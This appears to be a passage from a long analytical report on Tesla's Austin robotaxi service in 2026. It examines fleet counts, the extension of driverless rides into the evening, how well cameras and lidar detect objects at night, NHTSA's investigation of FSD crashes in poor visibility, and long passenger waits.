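| 13 May | 27 | 5 | 6 | CleanTechnica |

The late-April row comes from Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up*. Electrek and CleanTechnica both used Robotaxi Tracker's figures. Basenor took its counts from posts on X that seem to draw on the same site, so the rows agree partly because they share a source. The nearest official number is the 42 robotaxis that Bloomberg found on the Texas register on 28 May. This is close to the tracker's total, but the registration form has no question about which cars carry monitors.

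In June, Electrek wrote that the driverless fleet had peaked at 25 in late April. But the tracker's count reached 39 in mid-May, according to EVXL, so Electrek probably repeated an old figure.

All the numbers in the table overstate how many cars were working, because they are cumulative. A car stays in the count once the tracker has confirmed that it has run without a monitor. Of the 25 cars on the list in late April, only about 17 had been active in the previous week. If the same proportion held on 4 May, about 17 of Austin's 25 driverless cars were in regular use, and fewer would have been on the road at any one moment.

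### How much of the added time was dark

By a rough calculation, most of the time added in early May was in daylight, although Klender treated "evening" as "after dark" when he described the change as an extension into low light. No source gives either closing time, so the calculation assumes that driverless rides used to end at 3 p.m., a natural reading of "mid-afternoon", and that from 4 May they ended at 10 p.m., when Tesla closed the service in August.

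The sun set in Austin at about 8:11 p.m. on 4 May. Civil twilight, the period when the sky is still bright enough to make out objects without artificial light, ended at about 8:37 p.m. The seven added hours therefore divide as follows:

- 5 hours 11 minutes of daylight, from 3 p.m. to sunset
- 26 minutes of twilight
- 1 hour 23 minutes of darkness

Only a fifth of the new time was dark. The result hardly depends on the old closing time, since 2 p.m. or 4 p.m. would only add or remove an hour of sunshine. It depends heavily on the new one:

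| Assumed new closing time | Hours added after 3 p.m. | Of which dark | Dark share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 p.m. | 6 | 23 min | 6% |
| 10 p.m. | 7 | 1 h 23 min | 20% |
| Midnight | 9 | 3 h 23 min | 38% |
| 2 a.m. | 11 | 5 h 23 min | 49% |

The amount of night driving also depends on the season. With a 10 p.m. close, a driverless car would drive in the dark for a little under an hour in late June and about four hours in late December. Tesla extended the hours at a time of year when doing so added little night driving, and the nights kept getting shorter for the next seven weeks. It is unknown whether Tesla chose the date for that reason.

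Tesla's driverless cars may also have carried passengers in the dark before 4 May. The service opened at 6 a.m. If the cars without monitors started then too, which no source records, they would have run in darkness for about an hour each morning in late January and about 20 minutes in early May. Teslarati's description of the old timetable as "daylight hours" would then be slightly wrong for the mornings.

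The added hours brought heavier traffic. For a car without a safety monitor, driving in crowded streets at 5:30 p.m. may have been as large a step as driving in the dark at 9 p.m.

### Whether the evening validated the software

Klender wrote that consistent driverless performance after sunset "validates the robustness" of Tesla's software and its ability to cope with varied lighting. A long record of driverless night trips with few crashes and little remote help would be good evidence of that. But when his article appeared on 4 May, Tesla had completed at most an evening or two of such driving, and nobody had published any figures on it.

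The cars also drove very little after dark. Even if all 25 of Austin's driverless cars had worked until 10 p.m. and averaged 10 miles an hour, including waiting time, they would have driven a total of about 350 miles in the dark. EVXL estimated that the service had crashed about once every 57,000 miles up to early 2026, mostly with monitors aboard, and considered that rate poor. A fleet with the same crash rate would still have a more than 99% chance of driving 350 miles without a crash. Tesla would need about 171,000 crash-free miles after dark, or nearly 500 such evenings, to be 95% confident that the cars were doing better than that rate at night.

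Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, later gave a much larger total. He told investors on the second-quarter earnings call that the company had driven more than 380,000 robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents", according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. Tesla did not define "notable". The total also doesn't separate night from day, so it can't be used to test Klender's claim.

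The best argument for the software comes from the months before May. Monitored cars had been driving in Austin after dark since the launch, so Tesla had records of many nights on the same streets, including every time a monitor stopped the car. Those records may have validated the software before 4 May and led Tesla to lift the afternoon limit. Outsiders can't check, because Tesla has not published them. They can infer that Tesla was confident enough to put passengers in the cars with nobody at hand to stop them. That confidence is some evidence for the software, since a bad crash would seriously harm the company, but it is evidence about Tesla's judgement more than about the software.

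Musk's later remarks cast doubt on whether the question was settled in May. When Tesla moved the closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. in October, he wrote that the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. A system with this problem could still be safe enough for passengers, but Musk was describing a weakness in dim light five months after Klender had written of robust performance across lighting conditions.

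### Evening demand

Klender also argued that the new hours matched the peak in demand for rides, when people commute, dine and go out, so each car would earn more and collect more useful data. He cited no ride counts, but an evening peak is plausible, and the afternoon limit had kept driverless cars from serving the evening commute.

Passengers could already book a monitored car in the evening, so the change affected them less than the longer hours suggest. Tesla's gain depends on how it had been using the driverless cars after mid-afternoon, which no source shows. If they had been parked, moving the close from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m., with a 6 a.m. start, extended their daily service from 9 hours to 16. If an employee had been getting into the same cars for the evening, Tesla saved that person's wages but had no more cars to offer than before.

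A Reuters reporter who checked the Austin app eight times a day for three weeks in April found no cars available in 27% of cases, so more cars would have helped. With so many requests going unmet, Tesla could probably have filled extra evening capacity whether or not demand peaked then. The number of trips on the first evening could have shown whether people were willing to ride after dark with nobody in front, but Tesla did not release it. A Friday night in a restaurant district would have been a better test than that first evening, which was a Sunday or a Monday.

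The claim about data is weaker. A few hundred miles would add almost nothing to the billions that Tesla's customers had already driven on FSD, many of them presumably at night. Driverless trips show how the software works on its own, but Tesla needed many more of them to reveal rare problems.

### The path to 24-hour service

Klender expected that success in low light would let Tesla pursue "near-24-hour operations". According to Robotaxi Tracker, the Austin service had already been running around the clock with monitors since December, so the remaining step was to remove them from the late-night cars. The evening rides on 4 May showed that Tesla did not regard the afternoon limit as permanent, but they offered little information about later hours. Between midnight and dawn the roads are emptier, but more of the people on them have been drinking, and Tesla has to staff its remote desks all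 night for fewer fares.

The prediction came true in November, though less directly than Klender suggested. After the May extension, Tesla shortened evening service in August, then lengthened it by an hour in October.

Klender was also too hopeful about other cities. He thought that proven performance in Texas could speed up launches in Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas, which he still expected in the first half of 2026. Electrek reported at about the same time that Tesla had pushed those launches back, and on 13 May CleanTechnica reported that they were planned for the second half of the year. On 9 June the robotaxi fleet still operated only in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Insurance Journal. Klender reasoned that regulators often ask for evidence of safe driving by day and by night. Tesla would have needed to give them separate day and night figures for miles, crashes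 and remote interventions, and it has not published that breakdown for Austin.

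## Why darkness is hard for a car that drives by cameras alone

A camera emits no light, so after sunset it depends on headlights, street lamps and other light sources. An object that is obvious at noon can be hard to distinguish from the asphalt behind it at night. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, an essay that imagines two robotaxis on a wet, dark street in Austin, contrasts the eight cameras of Tesla's Cybercab with the lidar and radar on a Waymo. The two companies disagree about whether cameras are enough, but part of the answer follows from how a camera collects light.

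### Fewer photons, more noise

An image sensor is a grid of pixels. During each exposure, a pixel collects photons, the smallest units of light, and the electronics turn the total into a brightness value. Photons arrive at random, so the total varies between exposures even when the scene doesn't change. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is the square root of N. That is 100 photons, or 1%, when the average is 10,000, and 10 photons, or 10%, when the average is 100. This is the main reason pictures taken in the dark are grainy, and a better chip can't remove that grain because it comes from the light itself.

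Turning up the sensor's amplification brightens the picture but also amplifies the grain. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. This section assumes a camera with 50 pixels for each degree of its view. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, a person walking across the road 30 metres ahead moves about 5 pixels, compared with a small fraction of a pixel in a daylight exposure of a thousandth of a second. If the car is turning at 20 degrees a second, the whole scene blurs by about 33 pixels during the longer exposure.

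Other cars' headlights are many thousands of times brighter than the unlit road beside them. An exposure long enough to show the road overfills the pixels that face the headlights, so they record only their maximum value. Some of the light also scatters in the windscreen and lens and spreads a haze over the dark parts of the picture. Software can subtract the average haze but not its random variation. If the haze adds nine photons for every one from the road, a faint object becomes about three times harder to tell from its background.

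### A grey animal on a grey road

Suppose a pixel facing the road collects N photons and a neighbouring pixel, facing an object on the road, collects 5% more. The difference between them is 0.05N. Each count has a random error of about √N, and the two errors combine to √(2N), so the difference stands out from the noise by

0.05N ÷ √(2N) = 0.05 × √(N/2)

In dim light, with N = 200, the difference is only 0.5 times the noise, and nobody could identify the object from those two pixels. With a hundred times as much light, N = 20,000, the ratio rises only tenfold, to 5, which a common rule of thumb in imaging (the Rose criterion) treats as enough for reliable detection.

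Software can improve the ratio by averaging, because random errors partly cancel. Averaging over 100 pixels raises it tenfold, from 0.5 back to 5, and averaging over four successive frames doubles it. The gain from averaging pixels depends on how many the object covers, which depends on its distance.

Musk later gave grey kittens on grey tarmac as an example of a hard case. A kitten 15 cm tall and 25 cm long, seen from the side at 30 metres, covers about 340 pixels. With 200 photons in each pixel and 5% contrast, the ratio for the whole kitten is about 9. At 60 metres the kitten covers a quarter as many pixels, and if the car's headlights are the only light, each pixel also collects about a quarter as many photons. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the ratio to about a quarter, or 2.3. The ratio falls to 5 at about 41 metres.

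The distance is not very sensitive to the assumed photon count, and halving the light reduces it from 41 metres to 34. Contrast matters more. Lowering it from 5% to 1% reduces the distance to about 18 metres. Street lamps light the kitten equally however far away the car is, so the light reaching the camera fades more slowly with distance than it does under headlights alone.

In this calculation, averaging over three more frames extends the distance from 41 to about 58 metres and, at 30 frames a second, takes only another tenth of a second. But the software has to line the frames up while both the car and the kitten are moving, which is hard to do with a smudge it has not yet recognised as an object. Real asphalt also has stains, tar seams and patches that differ from their surroundings by far more than 5%, and averaging makes these sharper too because they are part of the scene. On a well-used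 street, the software may have enough light to register the kitten but still be unable to tell it from a road repair.

### Whether the car can stop in time

A car covers some distance before it starts to brake and more while it slows down:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), a reaction time of half a second and hard braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road give a stopping distance of 7.8 + 17.5, or about 25 metres. The table also includes a slower reaction time, closer to a human driver's, and a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

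| Assumptions | Stopping distance at 35 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, reaction 0.5 s | 25 m | 39 m |
| Dry road, reaction 1.5 s | 41 m | 59 m |
| Wet road, reaction 0.5 s | 38 m | 61 m |

Low-beam headlights usefully light the road for roughly 50 to 60 metres, and for less on the side facing oncoming traffic, where manufacturers aim the beam lower to avoid dazzling other drivers. On a dry road, a robotaxi travelling at 35 or 45 mph can stop within the range of its headlights. With 50 metres of light, the software can take an extra 1.6 seconds to react at 35 mph and still stop the car in time, but only about an extra half a second at 45 mph. On a wet road at 45 mph, it has no extra time.

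The car can brake for the kitten only once the software detects the animal, which may be at a much shorter distance than the beam reaches. If that happens at 41 metres, the car can stop comfortably from 35 mph and only just from 45 mph. At 30 metres, a car doing 45 mph would still be moving at about 25 mph when it reached the kitten. At 18 metres, the detection distance for 1% contrast, the car could not stop in time from either speed.

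An operator can offset some of this by driving more slowly. At 25 mph the car stops in about 15 metres, less than even the shortest of those distances. Driving 5 mph over the limit, as Tesla's cars did on the Austin police's test rides, adds 6 or 7 metres to the stopping distance in a 35 mph zone.

The case that matters most for safety is a person in dark clothing on an unlit stretch of road. A standing adult covers perhaps 20 times as many pixels as the kitten, so by the same arithmetic the software could pick the adult out at about twice the distance if the contrast were equal. Most of Austin's busier streets have lamps, though, and many people wear clothes that contrast well with the road.

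### Tesla's case for cameras

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, Colin Langan of Wells Fargo asked how the company would deal with sun glare, fog and dust, which he understood to blind cameras. Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He said the image signal processor in an ordinary camera washes out the scene and adds noise as it turns the sensor's readings into a picture. Tesla bypasses the processor and feeds what he called the "direct photon count" to its software. He said this lets a car drive almost straight at the sun and see "in what appears to be the blackest of night". He rated the cameras slightly better than the average person in fog.

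There is sound engineering behind this. An image signal processor prepares pictures for people, who want pleasing colours and smooth shading, and it can discard faint differences on the way. Suppose that a dark road registers at 2% of the sensor's full range. In a picture with 256 evenly spaced brightness levels, the road sits at about level 5, and an object 5% brighter differs by a quarter of a level, so rounding erases it. With 4,096 levels, as in many sensors' raw output, the same difference is about four levels. (Real processors space their levels more finely in the dark tones, so the loss is usually smaller than this.)

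But raw data can't supply photons that never reached the sensor, so N in the formula stays the same. The randomness of photon arrival is already in the readings before any processing. Bypassing the processor also doesn't remove the haze that a headlight spreads through the lens or recover detail from overfilled pixels. "Photon count" is a loose term too, because ordinary camera sensors measure accumulated charge, not individual photons.

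Musk went further in October 2026, when he wrote that cameras can "see very well in the dark" if the AI is "doing the photon count", Potter reported. This claim emphasises the neural network as well as the sensor. A network trained on a great deal of night driving learns what a faint, moving smudge at ankle height usually is, and can recognise it from less evidence than a simple threshold would need. Tesla has an unusual amount of such driving to train on because of its customers' cars. The advantage is greatest for common sights, such as pedestrians and parked cars. It is weaker for small animals on dark roads because they seldom appear in the data, and a car that failed to notice a cat may not have flagged the clip for study.

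The other argument for leaving out lidar is cost. Musk told investors on the same April 2025 call that a Tesla probably cost a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo, which uses "an expensive sensor suite". In 2019 he had said that "anyone relying on LiDAR is doomed", according to Fortune (2025). Cheaper cars also matter for safety if they let a good system replace more human drivers. But the price of lidar has since fallen sharply. Potter reported that Rivian, another electric carmaker, now puts it at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle. At that price, leaving out a single unit saves little relative to the cost of a car, so the case for doing so depends on cameras being good enough.

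### The case for lidar and radar

Lidar fires pulses of laser light and times their return, which takes about a third of a microsecond for an object 50 metres away. As Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk admits Tesla Robotaxi struggles to see pets at night. Lidar doesn't*, the sensor supplies its own light, so it works the same at midnight as at noon. If anything, it works slightly better at night, when there is no sunlight to add stray photons. Lidar also measures shape and distance instead of brightness, so a grey kitten on grey tarmac, which has almost no contrast in a photograph, still registers as a bump 15 cm high. Radar works similarly with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust and reveal how fast an object is moving, but it gives much coarser detail.

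The kitten is also hard for lidar to detect. If the laser takes a measurement every tenth of a degree, the points are almost 9 cm apart at 50 metres, and only about five land on the kitten, compared with about 20 at 25 metres. Dark fur weakens the echo further because it reflects little of the pulse. Lidar does not depend on street lighting or contrast, but the software must still decide whether five points are a cat, a plastic bag or an error.

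Waymo's current system uses 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars, according to Potter. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained the choice at an event held by the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). Dolgov accepted that cameras alone are "a very reasonable way to go" for a company that wants to roughly match human drivers or build a driver-assistance product. But for a driverless car that must be far safer than human drivers, he said, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. Safety may improve quickly at first, but it stops improving before it reaches the level the product needs.

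A simple model shows how such a plateau could arise. More training can remove mistakes the software makes by misreading good data, but not mistakes caused by information missing from the data. If one mistake in ten is of the second kind, even perfect software would make the car only ten times safer. The level of the plateau depends on that fraction, which Waymo does not appear to have published. The fraction also depends on how the car drives, because slowing down in poor light gives the cameras more time and more pixels.

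Dolgov also said that the different sensors are "not backups to each other". Each supplies something the others lack, and together they give a much better view than any one alone. The other sensors can still compensate when something blocks a lens. He described a Waymo that drove itself back to the depot after a branch lodged in its wipers and covered a camera, TechRadar reported.

In August 2025, his colleague Srikanth Thirumalai would not say whether camera-only cars were safe for public roads, and noted that the companies lacked comparable safety measures, according to Fortune. A year later he was blunter, saying that Waymo's own training had shown much better visibility with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," he added, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

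Waymo has spent heavily on these sensors and competes directly with Tesla, so its executives are not neutral. Their argument about darkness follows from the physics of the sensors, so readers don't have to take their word for it. Their argument about safety is harder to check. Adding sensors also adds hardware that can fail, and the software needs a way to resolve conflicting readings. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also used lidar and radar, and it suspended operations.

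### What studies of night-time detection found

The best experimental support for Musk's point about raw data comes from outside the car industry. For *Learning to See in the Dark* (2018), Chen, Chen and colleagues photographed very dim scenes with short exposures and again with exposures 100 to 300 times as long. They trained a neural network to predict the long exposure from the raw data of the short one. The network produced far cleaner pictures than a conventional image processor did from the same data. A network working on raw data can evidently recover much that the usual processing throws away.

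Their scenes were static, though, and the researchers judged the quality of the images rather than any decisions made from them. A network that has learned what scenes generally look like can fill in a plausible stretch of clean road where a dark animal is lying, producing an image that looks excellent but leaves out the animal the car needs to detect.

Evidence from ordinary traffic is less encouraging. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars that had automatic braking for pedestrians with cars that did not. The systems reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but Cicchino found no evidence that they did so on dark roads without street lighting. These were driver aids with older software, much less capable than FSD, so the result does not carry over directly to Robotaxi. Many such systems used radar as well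 as a camera, which suggests that adding just any second sensor does not solve the problem.

How the software combines the sensors seems to matter a good deal. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove 10,000 km in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and an infrared camera that lights the scene with its own flashes. Their network gave more weight to whichever sensor was delivering useful information, and it detected other vehicles in bad weather more reliably than single sensors did. They also found that fog scatters lidar pulses back to the sensor and clutters the measurements, so lidar's advantage in clear darkness can shrink badly on a foggy night.

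A thermal camera, which neither company lists among its sensors, may be the most promising sensor for detecting warm animals. It records the heat that objects give off and needs no light. In *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2015) added thermal images to colour ones, by day and by night, and the share of pedestrians that their detector missed fell by about 15%. A grey kitten on cool tarmac would look bright in a thermal image. Austin suits thermal cameras less well than most places, because asphalt heated by the summer sun can stay close to body temperature well into the evening.

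All four papers predate the software in Tesla's current cars, and detectors have improved a great deal since. The papers support Musk's claim that conventional processing wastes information, and Dolgov's claim that another kind of sensor adds information cameras lack. They can't show whether Robotaxi's cameras see well enough for the streets it serves. Tesla could show this by publishing the distances at which its cars detect people and animals on lit and unlit roads.

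### NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA has been investigating how the FSD software in customers' cars performs in reduced visibility. It opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The upgrade expanded the investigation from about 2.4 million vehicles to an estimated 3,203,754, including Model 3s from 2017 onwards, Model Ys from 2020 and every other Tesla model equipped with FSD since 2016. Electrek (2026) reported that an engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall.

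The agency counts nine crashes, one of them fatal and another with an injury, and is examining six more incidents that may be related. Tesla began to drop radar in favour of cameras alone in mid-2021. To manage the risk, it added a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to notice when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver. The specific defect NHTSA suspects is that this system fails to do so.

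In the crashes reviewed so far, NHTSA wrote, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an improved version of the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

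The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is a poor guide to how often the cameras fail. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Attentive drivers will also have prevented other crashes by taking over. The nine crashes are still good evidence that the cameras can fail without the software detecting it in time.

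Darkness is mostly outside the investigation. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", and notes in a footnote that headlights may clear darkness. The agency asks how far the system can detect objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare, with no separate category for night. The investigation and Musk's trouble with pets both concern cameras that deliver too little information, but the crashes involve glare, fog and dust. The overlap is therefore less direct than Potter suggested in writing that the investigation "overlaps directly" with Musk's problem.

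The investigation does not formally cover Robotaxi's unsupervised software either, because NHTSA limits it to the "Beta" and "Supervised" versions of FSD. But if Robotaxi uses the same detection system as those versions, the weakness that NHTSA describes would be more serious in a car with no driver. A driver who gets a late warning still has some chance of braking, whereas a robotaxi has nobody to warn, so its software must recognise on its own that the view is no longer good enough, and slow down or stop.

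Several of NHTSA's July requests directly concern the camera dispute. The agency wants a technical description of the direct photon count, the hardware and software versions that have it, and Tesla's assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. Musk's answer to Langan had suggested that the method was already in use. NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. Without the text, it is impossible to say whether an engineer was arguing for radar's return or describing a few past cases.

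Musk once wrote in a private message that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar existed, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting.

Other NHTSA requests concern the same trade-off between caution and convenience that leaves some robotaxis stuck in traffic. The agency asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and what it did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. NHTSA also asks whether 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk are accurate, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

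Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and failing to respond could bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the photon count and "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Potter reported that the investigation was still open in early October.

### A dog and a cat

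Cars from both companies have hit animals. In September 2025 a Model Y in Tesla's Austin service struck a dog that had run into the road. The dog ran off and did not appear to be hurt, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Tesla's crash report to NHTSA. All of Tesla's Austin cars still carried safety monitors then, so the car had an employee aboard, who did not prevent the collision either.

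IT之家 does not say whether it was dark, and the case may have little to do with cameras. If a dog appears 10 metres ahead of a car doing 35 mph, the car travels almost 8 metres during a half-second reaction. A sensor could help only if it detected the dog earlier, at the roadside, and the software predicted that the dog would run.

The other animal was KitKat, a nine-year-old tabby that a Waymo killed late one night in 2025. Waymo's cars carry lidar, so the death shows that the sensor doesn't always protect pets at night. Waymo said the cat darted under the car as it pulled away from a stop. If so, the main difficulty was the cat's position rather than darkness. A laser on the roof can't reach the ground beneath the car, so the software would have had to record that the cat had gone under and not come out.

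One collision each is little evidence of how often the two companies' cars hit animals, and no basis for comparing them, since Waymo has more than 4,000 cars and Tesla's Austin fleet had a few dozen at the time. The cat's death shows a gap in the case for lidar, which is about what a car can detect on the road ahead. The dog got away, but the car still hit it, so its escape isn't evidence for cameras.

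## A larger service area, few cars and long waits, May to August 2026

On 3 June 2026, a month after the first driverless evenings, Tesla began running cars without safety monitors across its whole Austin service area. Until then, those cars had operated only in part of South Austin. Reuters reported that Tesla's Robotaxi account on X had announced "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area".

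### What Tesla opened on 3 June

The area open to driverless cars more than doubled, from less than 123 square miles to at least 245, but the outer boundary of the service zone moved little, if at all. Press accounts made the enlargement sound bigger. Teslarati's *Tesla responds to Robotaxi skeptics with a massive move in Austin* reported that the geofence had stayed the same since 26 October 2025 and that Tesla had now more than doubled it. The whole zone already covered about 245 square miles in March, so doubling it would have produced about 490. But Robotaxi Tracker measured only 443 square miles in November, up from about 272 earlier in 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026).

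The zone was also much smaller than the federally defined metropolitan area, which covers five counties and more than 4,000 square miles. Tesla did not add the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park until December, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Teslarati includes Manor, a town to the east, in the June expansion, but IT之家 includes it in the November one. Tesla was in effect using "Entire Austin Metro area" as a name for its own zone, but Electrek seems to have taken the phrase literally when it wrote that the cars now covered "potentially thousands of square miles".

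According to Tesla North's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion* (2026), the change also opened major highways, including Interstate 35. Teslarati also listed I-35, along with Austin-Bergstrom airport and Tesla's car factory. Neither outlet described a highway trip, and the cars cannot necessarily use a highway just because it is inside the zone. In September a Cybercab bound for north Austin still could not take the highway. The airport is a clearer gain, since Tesla had excluded airport trips at launch. Booking still required an invitation.

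### How many cars served the zone

Electrek counted about 20 active driverless cars in Austin on 3 June, but gave the number as roughly 14 elsewhere in the same article. The lower figure may be Austin's share of a statewide total, because EVXL had reported 20 for all of Texas a week earlier. But CleanTechnica looked at Robotaxi Tracker's site that day and found 20 listed for Austin alone. The true number was probably between 14 and 20.

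There is no clear sign that Austin's driverless fleet shrank between early May and June 2026, and no sign that it grew. CleanTechnica had reported 27 driverless cars in the city on 13 May and concluded that the number had gone down. Electrek also described a shrinking fleet, and Quartz (2026) repeated that it had fallen from 25 to around 20. But the higher figures are cumulative, whereas the June ones cover only cars active in the previous week or so. Counted the same way as in June, Austin had about 17 driverless cars in early May.

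Monitored cars served the same streets. The usual figure of about 50 driverless and monitored cars combined comes from slides by Austin officials that Reuters cited in May and again in June. The slides were probably for a joint meeting of two council committees on emergency crews' encounters with self-driving vehicles. Staff posted the presentation for that meeting on 23 April, according to the agenda, City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026). If these are the right slides, the count dates from at least 11 days before evening service began and was about six weeks old when Reuters repeated it in June.

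The state's register gives firmer totals. Tesla had 42 cars listed across Austin, Dallas and Houston in late May and 59 on 9 June. Waymo had 577 in late May, Bloomberg reported, and more than 600 by 9 June.

### Cars per square mile

Dividing the driverless cars by the area open to them shows how thinly Tesla spread them:

| Date and count | Active driverless cars | Area open to them | Square miles per car |
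|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | about 17 | under 123 sq mi | under 7 |
| 3 June, higher count | 20 | 245 sq mi | 12 |
| 3 June, lower count | 14 | 245 sq mi | 18 |
| 3 June, lower count, tracker's larger area | 14 | 272 sq mi | 19 |

Each driverless car had roughly twice as much area to serve after the enlargement, perhaps nearly three times as much. Including monitored cars, Tesla had about one robotaxi for every five square miles in Austin, and the June change hardly affected that figure. Waymo had more than 250 cars in the city, and in March Electrek put Waymo's Austin zone at 90 square miles, which gives nearly three cars per square mile. Even if Waymo had doubled its zone since then, it would have had about seven times as many cars per square mile as Tesla.

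A thinner fleet means a longer drive to each passenger. If n free cars are scattered at random over an area A, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is about

d = ½ × √(A/n)

Suppose that the route by road is 1.3 times as long as the straight line and that the car averages 20 mph. The average drive to the passenger then takes:

| Free cars | In 122 square miles | In 245 square miles |
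|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 22 minutes |

Doubling the area adds about 40% to the drive to a pickup, because distance grows with the square root of the area. Waits grow by more than that, because passengers in a larger zone can take longer trips, which keep cars busy longer and leave fewer free.

Longer hours can also reduce the number of cars out at once, but only if something limits how long each car works in a day, such as charging, cleaning or a shortage of remote staff. Suppose that 20 cars can each work nine hours a day. If the service runs for nine hours, all 20 can be out at once. If it runs for 16 hours, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., an average of only about 11 can be out at any time. Together with the doubled area, that would cut the density of cars to little more than a quarter of what it had been. If the cars can work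 all 16 hours, only the larger area lowers the density.

All these figures are based on the full mapped area, which may overstate Tesla's coverage. *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that the map included places downtown that the cars would not serve, according to Robotaxi Tracker's creator. Enthusiasts found similar gaps in Austin's enlarged zone in December, IT之家 reported. Where there are gaps, the cars are less thinly spread than these figures suggest, but some people inside the zone cannot get a ride.

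### Waiting for a car in spring 2026

The best measurements of waiting times come from Austin in April, before Tesla lengthened the driverless hours or enlarged the driverless area. For three weeks, a Reuters reporter checked the wait in Tesla's app eight times a day, from morning through evening. The wait exceeded 15 minutes on about half the checks and was at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter. On 27% of checks, the app offered no car.

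Reuters did not make clear whether the "over 15 minutes" group included the checks that found no car. About half the checks offered a car within 15 minutes if it did, and fewer than a quarter if it did not. Either result is poor for a taxi service. By the formula above, a 15-minute drive to the passenger corresponds to about four free cars in the 245-square-mile zone, and a 25-minute drive to one or two. Tesla had 40 to 50 cars in Austin at the time, so most were busy or off the road. Reuters did not report where the requests started or break down the results by hour, so its figures cannot show whether evenings were worse than mornings.

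In Dallas, another Reuters reporter tried to travel about five miles from Southern Methodist University to City Hall on a Monday afternoon. He began at 4:55 p.m., when Uber was offering an 8-minute wait and a 22-minute ride. Tesla's app took 36 minutes to find him a car, which was another 19 minutes away. The car avoided the expressway, spent nearly 35 minutes on city streets and let him out at a car park a 15-minute walk from City Hall. The whole journey took nearly two hours. When he asked why the car had stopped there, a support agent told him that the area was "restricted" and that "we're still in the beta version". The area was inside the zone on Tesla's published map.

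His two other bookings downtown also meant walks of about 15 minutes. On one trip, to a farmers' market, the car left him on the far side of a freeway. A colleague in Houston managed one ride on a weeknight. When she tried to book a second, the app assigned her the same car, 13 minutes away, then cancelled. She found no other car for half an hour and took an Uber.

These test rides are anecdotes from two cities where Tesla had opened only weeks before. A Bloomberg reporter had much the same problems in late May and early June in Austin, where the service was almost a year old. Waits ran up to 30 minutes, and at times the app accepted no bookings, according to Insurance Journal. One driverless car arrived at a Tesla showroom but did not start the trip. The support agent advised the reporter to order another, which was 13 minutes away.

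No one appears to have repeated Reuters' three weeks of checks after the June enlargement, so its effect on waits is unmeasured. Complaints continued through the summer. On 24 August, *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* (Lambert, 2026) described a trip that a person could walk in about 45 minutes, and reported that the loudest complaints now came from Tesla's own ambassadors and repeat customers.

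### What the waits mean for evening use

Klender, writing for Teslarati in May, expected evening hours to make each driverless car busier. The waits support the part of his prediction that depends on demand. When more than a quarter of checks find no car, passengers are likely to use the extra hours. The Dallas reporter ran into the shortage just before 5 p.m., a time of day when Austin's driverless cars had not previously run.

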